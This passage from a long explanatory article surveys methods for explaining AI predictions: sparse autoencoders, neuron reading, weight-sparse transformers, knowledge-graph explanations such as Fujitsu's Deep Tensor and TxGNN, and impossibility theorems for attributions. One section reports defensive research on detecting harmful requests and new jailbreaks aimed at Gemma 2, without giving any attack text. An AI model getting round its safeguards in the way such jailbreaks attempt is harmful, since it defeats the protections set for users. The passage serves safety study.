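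*Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (SVDaily, 2025), a funding announcement, promises "direct, programmable access" to a model's "internal thoughts". In it, a co-founder of the Arc Institute, a research partner, credits Goodfire's tools with extracting new biological concepts from the DNA model Evo 2. The announcement gives no numbers, so a customer can't tell how many of these concepts were later confirmed or whether a simpler method would have found them.

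### Detecting harmful requests

In a more informative test in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether autoencoder components could help detect harmful requests to a chat model, Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including new jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards. They expected that a classifier using a few meaningful components would ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

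The baseline, a linear probe that takes a weighted sum of the layer's original activity, was nearly perfect on the new prompts. A classifier that used a single component couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 components did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the rebuilt activity, and these did significantly worse on the new prompts than probes trained on the original activity. The autoencoder had apparently discarded information needed for the task, and someone who reads only the components can't see what is missing.

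The components did help to find faults in the data, revealing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as brackets at the end, that a classifier could have used as a shortcut. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probes. A separate study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could detect such problems about as well. Autoencoders performed best on some of its datasets, but adding them to a set of other classifiers did not consistently improve performance.

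Smith and colleagues gave autoencoder research a lower priority after their test. They still recommend autoencoders for exploring unexplained failures, and they don't claim that one negative result settles the method's value. The test is strong evidence against using an autoencoder's components as a classifier when labelled examples are available, because a linear probe did better with less compute. It is weaker evidence about whether the components match the model's concepts, since the model may have no single concept of harmful intent.

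### Whether the components belong to the network

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. When each autoencoder had 131,000 components, only 30 per cent were shared between runs. They conclude that a set of components is a useful way to divide up the model's activity, not a complete list of what the model uses. A bank that retrained its autoencoder could therefore get different reasons for a prediction even though the network itself hadn't changed.

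Many components change from one training run to the next, but Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the stable ones carry most of the information needed to rebuild the network's activity and predict its output. Most unstable components respond to rare spellings or other surface details, and each has little effect alone. As a group, though, they often cover the same small region of activity in every run, even though the runs divide it into components differently. An auditor could therefore train several autoencoders and report only the components that recur.

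Recurring components aren't necessarily correct, because the penalty can favour the same mistake every time. The toy lender shows how. Suppose its model is a network with two clean neurons. The first, n₁, is 3 if there is a missed payment, the second, n₂, is 4 if card use is high, and both are otherwise 0. The next layer computes

score = 5 + 2n₁ + n₂ + ⅔n₁n₂

which gives the usual scores of 5, 11, 9 and 23. The refused applicant's activations are 3 and 4, the same as in the citation example. If the autoencoder has a component for the pattern (0.6, 0.8), the cheapest description of her is again that one component, at a strength of 4.5. The component for a missed payment stays at zero, although she missed one. Passing the rebuilt activations of 2.7 and 3.6 to the next layer gives a score of 20.5 instead of 23. Switching the merged component off then lowers the score to 5, which makes the combination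 look as if it were worth far more than 8 points.

Researchers call this merging "composition". A related fault is "absorption", in which a general component stays off because a more specific one covers the case. Smith and colleagues say a newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, has made substantial progress on both.

Nobody knows the correct components of a real language model's activity in advance, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data built from known components. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they report that the autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of these components. The figure may not apply to real networks, because their activity could be easier or harder to separate. Choosing the autoencoder with the smallest reconstruction error doesn't solve the problem, since *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*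 warns that this error may be a poor guide to usefulness.

### SHAP applied to components

A user might hope to combine the two approaches, using an autoencoder to supply the concepts and SHAP to measure how much each one counts. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tried this on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. Their autoencoder rewrote one layer as 32,768 components. They trained two classifiers to tell from these components whether a film review was positive. The sparse linear model was 76 per cent accurate, and the small neural network, which was limited to 116 components, was 74 per cent accurate.

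They computed each component's SHAP value for the classifiers, then amplified the component inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. Across the 116 components, the size of the average SHAP value had a rank correlation with the size of the effect of 0.26 for the linear model and 0.28 for the small network. The correlations for the direction of the effect were −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. On the small network, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed with one another better (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that the methods are right.

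Averaging the SHAP values explains much of the failure on direction. For the linear model, a component's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its average strength in 2,000 test sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the difference is close to zero and its sign is mostly due to chance. The model's plain weights had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction. SHAP values for single sentences avoid this problem but did little better. Over 100 sentences, their correlation with the direction averaged 0.14 and 0.09 among the active components.

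SHAP explained the classifiers, while the interventions tested GPT-2. Because the SHAP values for the linear model were exact, a low correlation between them and the intervention results may mean that the classifier and GPT-2 use the components differently. A company that trains a classifier on a language model's components may therefore be wrong to present the classifier's attributions as the language model's reasons.

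In a further test on 100 pairs of sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed either added a clause expressing an opinion or deleted the only word that expressed one. SHAP identified the components changed by an addition fairly well, with an AUC of 0.79, but scored 0.52 for deletions, close to guessing. The experiments cover one model, one layer and one task. When they scored only 20 components at a time, over ten random draws, no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

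### Reading neurons directly

In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. He now thinks the neuron detects V shapes, which cats' faces and angled cars share. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function.

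thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, notes that this 90 per cent isn't comparable with the 1.7 per cent from 2023. The models differ, and so do the tests. A closer comparison appears in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*: of 500 neurons sampled from GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 study, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent. But "one main meaning" is still a looser standard than predicting most of a neuron's activity. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely.

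Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests whether descriptions of neurons predict what the neurons do. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is easy because even a vague description can rule out most random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

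An explanation may still need too many neurons. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8 per cent of activations in part of the model, and its prediction error rose by 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, far too many for anyone to read through to understand one word of output.

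A neuron's effect on the output can be simpler than the range of texts that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that fires on a prompt about who wrote one of the Gospels and on another about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Part 2*, they used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as Google DeepMind had found with the components.

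### Networks trained to be sparse

Developers can also train the network itself to be sparse. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes language models trained so that most of their connection weights are zero. Because these zeros are part of the network, a reader can ignore the missing connections without losing anything, whereas an autoencoder's components only approximate a network's activity.

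For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance on the task. The part that remains is called a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the rest of the network couldn't easily replace it.

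*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up, compares sparse models, including one trained on computer code, with ordinary ones. It finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually in the sparse models, but not in the ordinary ones.

These sparse models have only some of the ability of ordinary language models, and a company can't make one by setting weights in its existing model to zero. OpenAI's researchers therefore also trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each layer's activity between the two. A developer could use a bridge to study a readable circuit in the sparse model and then test it in the original, but the translation has to be accurate, just as an autoencoder's reconstruction does.

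## Supporting a prediction with a knowledge graph

A lender who can read every step of a model still needs outside evidence that its scores are right, and a knowledge graph can supply some. Vendors say that such a graph shows the "basis" of an answer, but they use the word for different kinds of system. In some, a program finds the answer by searching the graph, so the facts it used are certain to explain the answer. In others, a separate model predicts and a program looks up supporting facts afterwards, or a language model writes an answer from facts that a program has put in its prompt. In both of these cases, the facts may not explain the output.

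### Triples and where they come from

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple, such as (overeating, causes, diabetes). The two entities are nodes of the graph, and the relation is the edge between them. A program can chain triples that share an entity. For example, the lender could store part of the refused applicant's file as:

- (applicant, has loan, loan 1)
- (loan 1, has record of, missed payment)
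- (applicant, holds, card 1)
- (card 1, has level of use, high)

*"Trustworthy and Explainable AI" Achieved Through Knowledge Graphs and Social Implementation* (Fuji, Nakazawa and Yoshida, 2020) describes how Fujitsu builds its graphs. Experts define the kinds of entity a field needs, such as patients, genes and diseases, and the kinds of relation between them. The facts come from public sources, such as journal articles and government databases, and from private ones, such as a bank's own records. Fujitsu now also has software that automatically turns manuals and other documents into graphs.

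Each step can introduce errors. Hydroquinone and 1,4-dihydroxybenzene are the same chemical, and if the software treats them as two, a search under one name misses every fact filed under the other. If it merges two people, somebody else's missed payment can end up on the applicant's file. Software that reads articles can also overlook a "not". The longer a path is, the more likely it is to contain an error. If each triple has a 95 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, a path of three triples has about an 86 per cent chance of being entirely right.

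Graphs also have gaps. Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, used a medical graph of 17,080 diseases, 92 per cent of which had no approved drug. The graph also contained fewer facts of other kinds about rare diseases, because researchers have studied them less. A missing triple therefore doesn't mean the fact is false. Link prediction estimates whether a missing triple is true, for instance whether a known drug would treat a disease that has no treatment.

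### Searching the graph for the answer

A rule learner looks for patterns that recur in the known facts and uses them to fill gaps. *Effects of Locality and Rule Language on Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2023) gives this example:

capital(x, y) ⇒ inCountry(y, x)

The rule is that if country x has the capital y, then y is in x. The program can count how often the rule holds. If the graph lists 190 capitals and places 171 of them in the right country, the rule has a confidence of 90 per cent. The other 19 are probably gaps in the graph rather than exceptions to the rule, so this figure understates how reliable the rule is.

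The toy lender could write its one-rule model in the same form:

has loan(x, y) and has record of(y, missed payment) ⇒ refuse(x)

The program follows a path in the graph from the applicant to her loan and then to a missed payment, and applies a rule that rejects applications with such a path. It uses only the rule and these two facts, so the path is a faithful explanation of the decision. If the lender deletes the missed payment, the program no longer rejects her application.

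Other systems, called path-based reasoners, move from entity to entity until they reach an answer, often using a neural network to select each step. The path shows which facts led to the answer, but not why the network selected that path over others. If a system adds up the support from many rules, a single path is only part of the explanation.

### Looking up a path after the prediction

Many link predictors give each entity and relation a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compute a triple's score from its three embeddings rather than by following paths. *LinkLogic* (2024) notes that these models are among the most widely used for link prediction and are typically black boxes to their users.

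TransE, which Antoine Bordes and colleagues published in 2013, is one of the simplest. It treats an entity's embedding as a position and a relation's embedding as a movement. If a triple is true, moving from the first entity by the relation should lead close to the second:

score = −(distance between [first entity + relation] and second entity)

Training moves the embeddings so that known triples get small distances, while false ones, made by swapping in a random entity, get larger distances.

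Suppose a drug is at (1, 0) and "treats" is the movement (0, 1). Their sum is (1, 1). A disease at (1, 1) is at distance 0 from this sum, the best possible score, and a disease at (−0.5, 1) is at distance 1.5. TransE therefore ranks the disease at (1, 1) first. It computes this ranking by adding the drug's position and the movement, then comparing the sum with each disease's position, without following a path in the graph.

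The graph may also record that the drug targets a gene and that the gene is associated with the disease. A tool can find this path afterwards and display it next to the prediction. The path is a good reason to study the drug, but it doesn't explain the score. Deleting both facts after training wouldn't change the score, because TransE computes it from only the three embeddings. The two facts may have affected those embeddings during training, but the path can't show whether they did.

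*Interaction Embeddings for Prediction and Explanation in Knowledge Graphs* (2019) describes a method that predicts a triple with an embedding model, then explains the prediction by searching for paths between the triple's two entities, using the embeddings to narrow the search. The paper rates each explanation by the number of similar structures elsewhere in the graph. This measures how well other facts support the prediction, but not whether the model relied on the path.

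Some check of this kind is essential because a large graph contains paths between almost any two nodes. Huang and colleagues' graph has 123,527 nodes and 8,063,026 edges, an average of at least 65 edges per node. If none of the routes overlapped, three steps from a typical node would reach about 275,000 nodes, more than twice as many as the graph contains. A three-step path from a drug to a disease is therefore weak evidence on its own. Before relying on such a path, a user should find out how often the same search produces an equally good one for drugs that don't work.

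### Removing facts and checking the prediction

A researcher can test whether a prediction depends on a fact in a knowledge graph by removing the fact and checking whether the prediction changes. Data scientists test a model's input features in a similar way. The right procedure for a graph depends on how the system uses the graph.

| What produces the answer | How to test a cited fact |
|---|---|
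| A search along paths | Delete the fact and search again |
| Embeddings fixed during training | Delete the fact, retrain and compare rankings |
| A neural network that reads the graph at each prediction | Delete the fact from the graph and rerun the network |
| A language model that reads retrieved facts | Delete the fact from the prompt and rerun the model |

Kelpie (Rossi et al., 2022) applies this test to embedding models. *From Latent to Lucid* (2024) defines the two kinds of explanation Kelpie produces. A necessary explanation is the smallest set of facts that, if removed before retraining, stops the model from making the prediction. A sufficient explanation is the smallest set of facts that, if added to other entities, leads the model to make the same prediction for them. The 2024 paper equates faithfulness with the necessary kind.

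*Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025) describes how Kelpie avoids retraining the whole model for every candidate, which would take too long. Kelpie first filters the candidate facts. To test the removal of a fact about the drug, it then retrains only the embeddings in triples connected to the drug and measures how far the predicted triple drops in the ranking. It tries sets of up to four facts.

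A simplified version of the TransE example illustrates such a test. In this version, retraining moves only the drug's embedding and places it at the average of the positions that its facts imply. The fact that the drug targets the gene implies (0, 0), and the fact that it causes a certain side effect implies (2, 0). These average to the drug's original position, (1, 0).

| Removed fact | Drug's position | Distance to predicted disease | Distance to other disease | Rank of prediction |
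|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Targets the gene | (2, 0) | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Causes the side effect | (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

A doctor would probably find the gene more convincing than the side effect, but only removing the side effect moves the predicted disease out of first place. Both removals increase the disease's distance by the same amount, so someone who looked only at its score would conclude that the two facts matter equally.

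Removing facts one at a time can miss redundant ones, because if either of two facts is enough for the prediction, removing just one changes nothing. *Explainable Representations for Relation Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (2023) groups the information that two entities share into aspects and removes one aspect at a time, so it could also find that none is necessary, even when several are sufficient. It also runs the model on each aspect alone and calls an aspect sufficient if the prediction stays the same, which can reveal the redundancy. Kelpie can detect such redundancy by removing several facts together.

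Retraining can also change a ranking by chance, so researchers should first retrain the model a few times with nothing removed to see how much the ranking varies. Freezing most of the embeddings reduces this variation but makes the test approximate, since full retraining would let the removal affect the whole graph.

*LinkLogic* notes that researchers haven't agreed on how to evaluate explanations of embedding models. It introduces a benchmark of family relationships, where a person can work out which facts imply a new one. For example, if Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carl's father, Ann is Carl's grandmother. But an embedding model might have predicted this from a surname or a home town, and a faithful explanation would then look wrong. Newer explainers such as *eXpath* (2024), which uses rules about paths, also need a removal test before a user can treat their output as the model's reasons.

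### Fujitsu's Deep Tensor

Fujitsu (2017) announced that it had combined a knowledge graph with Deep Tensor, its neural network for graph-structured data. Deep Tensor makes the prediction, and Fujitsu describes the knowledge graph as "a support technology".

The system first estimates which parts of the input mattered. *Inference Factor Identification Technology for Explaining Inference Result Made by Deep Tensor* (Matsuo, Oki and Maruhashi, 2020) describes a method for this that closely resembles LIME. Deep Tensor compresses each input graph into a small block of numbers (the core tensor) and feeds it to a neural network. The explanation tool fits a LIME-style formula to these numbers, using other graphs with similar core tensors as the nearby cases. It then converts the formula's slopes into a contribution for each edge of the input graph. Matsuo and colleagues say this list of contributions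 isn't an adequate explanation until someone who understands the field relates it to what the data represent.

*Explainable AI Through Combination of Deep Tensor and Knowledge Graph* (Fuji, Morita and colleagues, 2019) describes a Fujitsu program that matches the parts of the input that contributed to a prediction to entities in a knowledge graph, then searches for paths from those entities to the predicted result. *AIはなぜその答えを導き出したのか* (2018), a Japanese article about the system in Fujitsu Journal, calls the contributing parts the "reason" and the facts in the graph the "basis". The distinction is useful, as long as readers remember that the "reason" is an estimate from a surrogate model.

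In the main example, from genomic medicine, Fujitsu trained Deep Tensor on 180,000 records linking mutations to diseases and built a knowledge graph of more than 10 billion items from 17 million medical papers. For one mutation in the gene AGTR1, the program displayed a path through losartan, a drug that targets the gene, to tachycardia, an abnormally fast heartbeat. Fuji and colleagues say the user could judge the link by reading the two papers on the path instead of all 34 about the mutation.

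That would save a lot of work, but the program selected the two papers because they connect the mutation to the disease, and the other 32 could contain evidence against the link. The path also runs through a drug that is related to tachycardia in some way, so it does not establish that the mutation causes tachycardia.

Fujitsu Journal states that the system had already cut the time between analysis and report from two weeks to one day. The 2019 paper describes its test as a simulation and leaves for future work whether medical experts find the evidence convincing.

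Fuji and colleagues also tested the first stage on network traffic records that included known attacks. The three factors that Deep Tensor ranked highest matched the log entries of the real intrusion 23 to 52 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 28 per cent for an existing method. Such matches are useful to an analyst looking for the attack, but they don't measure faithfulness, because Deep Tensor may have detected the attack from other entries.

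*Fujitsu, Kyoto University Develop Explainable AI Verification System* (2021) describes a later system that puts the explanation into words. Its developers interviewed genomics researchers to collect patterns of explanation. The software picks the patterns that best fit the factors that contributed to Deep Tensor's prediction and uses them to write sentences. Specialists judged the text appropriate, which is evidence that the explanations are plausible. Because the patterns came from specialists, the software may be unable to describe a factor that no specialist would have considered.

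A credit example from Fuji, Nakazawa and Yoshida shows that the same evidence from a graph can support opposite predictions. Deep Tensor rated company A using records of its transactions with other companies, and its payments to company B contributed most to the result. A financial knowledge graph showed that the two companies shared directors, major shareholders and a parent company. Fuji and colleagues infer from these ties that A's business is stable and A is a low-risk borrower. If Deep Tensor had rated A as high-risk, a bank could have used the same ties to support that rating, since companies with the same parent may fail together.

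The bank could test whether the payments to B mattered by deleting them from the input and running Deep Tensor again. Deleting the shared directors from the financial graph wouldn't change the rating, because the program looked them up only after Deep Tensor had produced it.

### TxGNN

Huang and colleagues built TxGNN to find new uses for existing drugs. It scores each drug-disease pair for indication (the drug may treat the disease) and contraindication (patients with the disease shouldn't take the drug).

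TxGNN is a graph neural network. It starts with random numbers for every node, then repeatedly adds information averaged from the node's neighbours, so a drug's embedding comes to depend on the genes and diseases around it. For diseases with little data, it borrows from the embeddings of similar diseases. It then multiplies the matching numbers in the disease, relation and drug embeddings, adds up the products and converts the total to a probability:

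probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

For example, if the embeddings are (1, 2) for the disease, (1, 0.5) for the relation and (2, 1) for the drug, the total is 1 × 1 × 2 + 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 3, which gives a probability of 95 per cent. This last step doesn't use paths, but TxGNN recomputes the embeddings using the graph's edges each time it runs, so researchers can remove facts and rerun the network without retraining it.

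Huang and colleagues measured accuracy with AUPRC, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model ranks true drug–disease pairs above false ones. When the test diseases already had some known drugs, TxGNN scored 0.913 for indications, compared with 0.873 for the best of eight other methods. When the researchers withheld all the drugs for the test diseases, TxGNN's score was 19.0 per cent higher than the next best method's for indications and 23.9 per cent higher for contraindications.

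The hardest test held out whole groups of related diseases and removed some of the surrounding facts. Across nine such groups, TxGNN's lead for indications ranged from 0.5 to 59.3 per cent and averaged 25.72 per cent, while its lead for contraindications averaged 18.67 per cent. The abstract gives larger gains of 49.2 and 35.1 per cent, but the averages give a better idea of what a user could expect for a new disease.

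Huang and colleagues also compared new predictions with the medical records of 1.27 million adults in a New York health system. Doctors had prescribed TxGNN's top candidates for the relevant diseases more often than a typical drug, though less often than approved ones. This suggests that the predictions agree with medical practice, although the researchers accept that other factors could partly explain the pattern. In another test, TxGNN ranked two of ten recently approved drugs in the top 5 per cent. Random rankings would place at least two there about 9 per cent of the time.

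### What TxGNN's paths explain

After TxGNN is trained, a separate tool learns which edges the model doesn't need and gives every edge an importance between 0 and 1. It then displays paths of important edges that connect the drug to the disease.

Huang and colleagues tested these importances by removing edges. When they kept only the edges with an importance above 0.5, 14.9 per cent of the total, AUPRC fell only from 0.890 to 0.886. When they kept only the other 85.1 per cent, it fell to 0.628. This is much better evidence of faithfulness than Fujitsu offers for Deep Tensor, because it measures how the model responds when edges are removed.

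TxGNN's developers conclude that the explanations accurately reflect the model's internal reasoning, but the test supports a narrower claim. Of the graph's 8 million edges, 14.9 per cent is about 1.2 million, while a clinician sees only a few paths. The result is also an average over many predictions. To show that a path explains a particular score, researchers would have to remove that path's edges, rerun TxGNN for that drug and disease, and compare the change with the effect of removing other edges nearby. The Kempner Institute's *With TxGNN, Kempner Researchers Introduce an AI “Dr. House” to Find Treatments* describes the paths more modestly, as a trail that experts can follow to check plausibility and safety.

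Even a faithful path may not tell a doctor whether a drug would help. For Kleefstra syndrome, a rare genetic condition that causes speech delay, TxGNN ranked zolpidem, a sleeping pill, first. The path ran through GABRG2, a gene linked to autism, which is often part of the syndrome. A sedative seems wrong for patients whose brain cells are underactive, but Huang and colleagues cite anecdotal reports and some clinical studies in which zolpidem temporarily stimulated such cells. The support for treatment comes from those reports and studies rather than from the path, because a drug that worsens a disease could also act on a gene associated with it.

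The researchers also tested the paths as explanations on five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists. Each judged 16 of TxGNN's predictions, 12 of which were correct. With explanations, accuracy rose from 54.2 to 79.2 per cent, average confidence from 2.4 to 3.5 out of 5, and average time from 18 to 58 seconds. Eleven of the 12 participants found the predictions and explanations valuable.

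The increase in accuracy is hard to interpret, because the paths may have helped people to recognise good predictions or simply made them more willing to agree. Someone who agreed with all 16 predictions would have been right 75 per cent of the time. Participants without explanations scored well below that, and those with explanations scored only slightly above it. Accuracy on the four wrong predictions would help to separate the two possibilities, since greater willingness to agree would lower it. The study had only 12 participants, and the p-value of 0.044 doesn't account for its multiple comparisons, so the benefit also needs confirming in a larger study, as Huang and colleagues suggest.

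### Language models that answer from a graph

Fujitsu's current graph product supplies facts to a language model. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program looks up material relevant to a question and adds it to the model's prompt. Fujitsu (2024) announced a version that builds a knowledge graph from a company's regulations, manuals and videos, and said the language model could use it to "show the basis for its output". Fujitsu's *Trust in AI deep dive* recommends the product for answering staff questions and finding the causes of system failures. Deep Tensor is also still in use, and Fujitsu's *Free access to APIs and web applications of our technology* lists it as part of Galileo XAI, a financial services product from LARUS.

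Facts in a language model's prompt can influence its answer, unlike a path that a program looks up after the model has answered. But the model may answer from what it learned in training and cite a retrieved fact that happens to agree, or rely on one retrieved fact and cite another.

Suppose the toy lender gives a language model the applicant's three facts and asks whether to lend to her. The model recommends refusal and cites her short credit history. The lender can delete the credit history from the prompt and ask again. If the model still recommends refusal, the cited fact wasn't necessary for the recommendation. If the model recommends lending once the missed payment is deleted, its original answer depended on a fact missing from its explanation. The lender should run each version of the prompt several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

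Deleting a fact may have no effect if another retrieved document repeats it or the model learned it in training. The lender can also change the fact everywhere it appears, for example from a missed payment to a clean record, and see whether the answer changes. This works well for facts about an applicant, which are unlikely to be in the model's training data. If the fact is well known, the model's answer may stay the same despite the edit, which would at least show that the retrieved text didn't determine it.

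Fujitsu's main published result for the system is a 2.4 per cent improvement over other methods on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. In a July 2026 article, Fujitsu says it designed the system to address hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. The result and the aim both concern whether answers are right, so a system could improve on both while citing facts that had no influence on its answers.

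The 2024 announcement also describes two tools for auditing answers. One checks whether the answer is consistent with the facts cited for it. This can catch a cited fact that contradicts the answer, but not one that agrees with the answer without having influenced it. The other analyses the language model's internal activity to find what the answer was based on. In a test on traffic violations, Fujitsu says it showed which parts of the images and of a graph of traffic law the model had focused on. This comes closer to explaining the answer, but the announcement doesn't mention any test with those parts removed. Fujitsu has since published some of its graphs with a program for evaluating them, so outside researchers could delete the cited facts and check whether the answers change.

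## What a correctly computed attribution cannot tell you

Many of the problems with attributions so far have come from random sampling, an unsuitable baseline or a surrogate that fits badly. A lender who avoids all of these can still misread an exact attribution, because it compares a prediction with a baseline, which is often not what people want to know.

### Two models with the same attribution

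Take a feature x that can have any value, such as an applicant's debt in units of £10,000, and two models that read nothing else:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both models output 0 for an applicant with no debt and 1 for an applicant who owes £10,000. With a baseline of 0, the attributions must add up to the difference between these outputs, and x is the only feature that can receive any of it. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients therefore give x an attribution of 1 in both models.

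At x = 1, though, the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is 3 − 4x = −1, so a small increase in debt raises f and lowers g. If the applicant pays off a tenth of her debt, f falls to 0.9 and g rises to 1.08. Under g, she would have to repay more than half of her debt to bring her score below 1.

The attribution is correct for both models, since it compares owing £10,000 with owing nothing. But an applicant who hears that her debt "added 1 to her score" will probably assume that paying some of it off would help.

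### When attributions are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would have had if its function were the whole model.

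The theorem also requires a class of models rich enough to include, for any behaviour near the input, models that behave that way there but follow different straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify. Some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and the feature must take more than a few values. The theorem therefore applies to debt or income but not to the toy lender's yes/no facts.

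The proof works by changing the model far from the input. For example, let h(x) equal x from 0.9 upwards and fall in a straight line from 1 at x = 0 to 0.9 at x = 0.9. Near x = 1 this model is identical to f, but its attribution is h(1) − h(0) = 0. Changing h(0) can produce any other attribution, and the same method works for a model that falls near x = 1. So for any attribution, there are two models that have it but behave in opposite ways near x = 1.

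Suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to say whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. The user's chance of being right depends on the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the lowest chance among rising models and the lowest chance among falling models add up to at most 100 per cent. A user can reach that total without the attribution, by tossing a coin (50 and 50) or always answering "rises" (100 and 0), so the attribution guarantees nothing beyond a guess.

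This result covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions mislead about most of the models a lender would train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at typical cases, starting with random curves such as ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. With a baseline split evenly between −0.8 and 0.8, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope there for about 31 per cent of these curves.

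They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tables (including one of credit approvals) and three image collections. For changes of up to a tenth of a feature's range, they tested whether attributions could predict if raising the feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tables. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. Asking about small changes favours methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, but users do ask such questions.

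Attributions still have some uses. In a linear model, dividing a feature's attribution by the feature's distance from its baseline value gives the model's weight for that feature. A gradient correctly describes how the output responds to any small enough change in the input. A complete attribution is a valid breakdown of the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline.

An attribution of zero is especially easy to misread, because a feature with a zero can still affect the prediction, as the model h shows. With yes/no features, a zero can also come from effects that cancel, for example if a fact adds 6 points on its own and removes 6 when another fact is present. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that misread Shapley values near zero as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

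### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on the inputs needed to answer it. To find out whether paying off a little debt would help, the lender can compare the model's outputs with debt at 1 and at 0.9.

The same approach shows whether the lender would have accepted the refused applicant without her missed payment. The missed payment has a Shapley value of 10, and subtracting that from her score of 23 suggests that she would have scored 13 and still been refused. But running the model without the missed payment gives 9, so the lender would have accepted her.

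Answering broader questions takes more runs. Suppose a developer wants to know whether any change of up to 5 per cent in a feature can move the output by 1 per cent, and knows that the output never changes faster than the input. According to the paper's formula, five runs with random changes to one feature would detect such an effect 92 per cent of the time. For ten features that may act together, such as the pixels of a watermark, detecting it more than 90 per cent of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

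Direct queries also cover only the questions someone thought to ask, so a developer looking for unknown faults can still use attributions to find suspicious features, then test those features by changing them.

### Correlated features and rankings that flip

An attribution can describe one model exactly and be wrong about another model trained on the same records. The toy lender's formula and the alternative, which uses credit history instead of card use, fit the lender's records equally well. With a clean file as the baseline, the attribution is 8 points for card use and none for credit history under the lender's formula, and the reverse under the alternative.

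Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, build a theorem on this kind of conflict. They consider three properties that a ranking of features might have:

- **Faithful:** it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a larger attribution.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every model in the class.
- **Complete:** it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of SHAP.)

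No ranking can be complete, stable and faithful if two models in the class rank the same two features in opposite orders. In the toy example, a complete ranking has to put either card use or credit history first, and a stable one has to keep that order for both formulas, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

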